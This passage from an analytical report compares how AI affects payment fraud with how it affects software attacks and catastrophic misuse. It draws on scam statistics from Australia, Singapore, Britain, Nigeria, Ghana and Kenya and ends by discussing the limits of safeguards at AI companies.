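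Australia's phone companies have blocked 2.8 billion scam calls since 2020 under an industry code. According to their trade body, reports of scam calls were 74% lower in 2025 than in 2021. Total scam losses were higher in 2025, at A$2.18 billion compared with A$1.8 billion in 2021, and online scams now cause the largest losses. Fewer Australians are using the reporting service behind the 74% figure, so that figure overstates the fall in calls. Losses reported to the service fell 17% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*.

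Singapore has the clearest fall in scams. Cases dropped in 2025 for the first time in eight years, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that cases fell by another 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Thefts of S$100,000 or more fell fastest, by 24.5%. The police credit several measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to stop scammers posing as officials, and restrictions on the services that scammers rely on. The figures show that a country can reduce fraud while AI improves, but not which measure worked, because the measures overlap.

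Even in Singapore, some fraud moved outside the payment system. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases, about one in 285, in which scammers persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because gold is harder to trace. Someone has to collect the gold in person, so scammers lose the speed and scale that make AI useful to them.

### What makes payment fraud unusual

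Fraud is one of the few crimes in which both sides make thousands of attempts a day and learn the result quickly. Other harmful uses of AI lack some of these features.

| Feature | Payment fraud | Attacks on software | Attacks that could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Many and small | Many, but one flaw can expose thousands of victims | Very few |
| Feedback | Minutes for the fraudster, days or weeks for the provider | Fast for the attacker, sometimes months for the victim | Almost none before the first success |
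| Harm | Money that institutions can count and sometimes return | Often hard to price, and nobody can take back copied data | Irreversible |
| Who can see the attack | The provider, or the system that carries the payment | Usually only the victim | Possibly no one until late |

A loss rate is a good measure of the offense-defense balance only when losses are frequent and someone counts them. A fast response matters everywhere, but responding within 30 minutes helps more when the harm can still be reversed.

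### Attacks on software

In October 2026 TechCentral reported a global scramble after hackers seized on flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The people who maintain such software can publish a corrected version, but each website's operator has to install it, whereas Safaricom protected every customer by changing its SIM-swap procedure once.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so sites that update late become easier to attack. Nigeria's 24-hour payment limit, by contrast, works just as well when criminals know about it. The lesson that defenders should favor simple limits over secret detection rules therefore applies only partly to software, because an operator can limit what a compromised program can reach but still has to fix the program.

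Software attacks also give less warning than phone scams. A scammer has to persuade people one at a time, so a provider can learn from the first hundred victims, whereas an attacker who can exploit a software flaw can hit thousands of sites on the same day. If AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and using it, operators who update their software monthly will suffer much more than a payment provider that retrains its fraud model monthly.

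In the long run, software could favor defenders more than payments do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain once they can find most of their own flaws. A developer can use AI to search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired, but a payment provider can't fix its customers' vulnerability to fraud in the same way.

Fraud records are little help in judging this contest, because most payment criminals now deceive people instead of attacking software. In UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that malware and remote-access attacks have declined, while scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62%. Both companies sell protection against such scams, but SABRIC also found that criminals prefer to deceive people. If AI made it cheaper to break into a banking app than to deceive its user, criminals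 would probably switch, and we could not predict that from past fraud figures.

### Attacks that need to succeed only once

British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025. That is a useful defense against theft because it prevents most of the loss. But if each attempt could kill thousands of people, a defense with a 70% chance of stopping each one would have only a 34% chance of stopping three in a row. Even a defense with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt would probably fail at least once in 100 attempts.

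A bank improves its model by studying the frauds it missed, but no one can plan to learn from catastrophes that way. Years without an attack are also weak evidence of safety. If the risk of an attack were 26% a year, a country would still have a one in twenty chance of going ten years without one. Loss rates are the best measure in payments, but here they would stay at zero until a disaster happened.

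Most of the evidence then comes from failed attempts and near misses, so the Nigerian problem of institutions that don't report is more serious here than in payments. Leaving out one ₦50,000 theft barely changes the national total, but a report of a suspicious order for a dangerous material could be the only warning.

Making institutions pay for fraud losses seems to have improved defenses among Britain's weakest payment firms, but this approach works badly for harms larger than a company can pay for. A bank can refund one customer after another and stay in business, while a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of harm, so liability for the last $99 billion gives it no reason to be careful. Governments would have to require precautions beforehand and check them, without the steady flow of cases that lets a court or regulator see which precautions work.

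Controls that don't depend on judging someone's story carry over much better. A supplier of dangerous materials can refuse to ship to an unverified buyer, however convincing the buyer's AI-written application is, just as a persuasive caller can't talk a customer into revealing the secret key stored on a chip card. Delays also help, because a plot that takes months to prepare gives defenders more time than a payment that takes seconds. Layers of defense may also work better than they do against APP fraud, where a single deception can defeat them all. A plotter has to obtain materials, equipment and skills separately, and may be arrested after failing to get one of them. This advantage is smaller against an insider who already has access to several.

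### Do the weakest adopters decide the outcome?

Murphy and Stone's argument about organizations that update late fits payments partly because small institutions have little to gain from better defenses. Suppose a monitoring system costs ₦50 million a year and halves an institution's fraud losses. At Nigeria's 2025 loss rate, a bank that handles ₦10 trillion loses ₦220 million a year, so the system would save it ₦110 million. A microfinance bank that handles ₦20 billion loses ₦440,000, so it would save ₦220,000. The system would have to be more than 200 times cheaper for the small bank to buy it for its own protection, even if the bank's mule accounts were costing other banks' customers far more.

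An institution's size is a poor guide to its weakness, though. In Ghana, the money involved in fraud at small deposit-takers, such as rural banks and savings companies, rose by 77% in 2025 to GH¢8 million. One institution accounted for GH¢4.1 million of that, and without it the total would have fallen. The country's largest failure was a GH¢36 million case of cash suppression at a bank, which made up 63% of the money involved in fraud at all banks. Still, rural and community banks accounted for 90% of the cash suppression among small deposit-takers. A branch with three employees can't easily have one person take the cash and another record it, and AI does little to change that.

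A weak participant matters less when a stronger one can protect it. An M-Pesa agent with a basic phone doesn't need a fraud model, because Safaricom can lock the agent's till to one place and refuse a suspicious SIM swap. Ghana removed doubtful agents in 2024, and the number of active agents grew by 21% to 491,057 the next year. Fraud at payment providers still rose, which suggests that better agents give little protection against a caller who deceives the customer directly. In Nigeria, NIBSS could score incoming payments for every small bank, or cap what a new institution's accounts can receive in a day. Either would protect the rest of the system without waiting for each institution to buy its own defenses.

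Websites have no central operator like Safaricom, so a neglected server stays open to attack until its owner secures it. The damage is often limited to that owner and its customers, unless attackers use the server to reach others. But one weak supplier could be enough for catastrophic misuse, since the attacker doesn't need to succeed anywhere else.

AI companies are suppliers too, and when one model refuses to run a scam, as in Squire's simulation, a fraudster can choose another. When the harm comes from thousands of small thefts, a refusal still helps by raising some criminals' costs. When a single success would be catastrophic, protection is only as strong as the safeguards of the least careful company with a capable enough model. A payment network can cut off a bank that ignores its rules, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.
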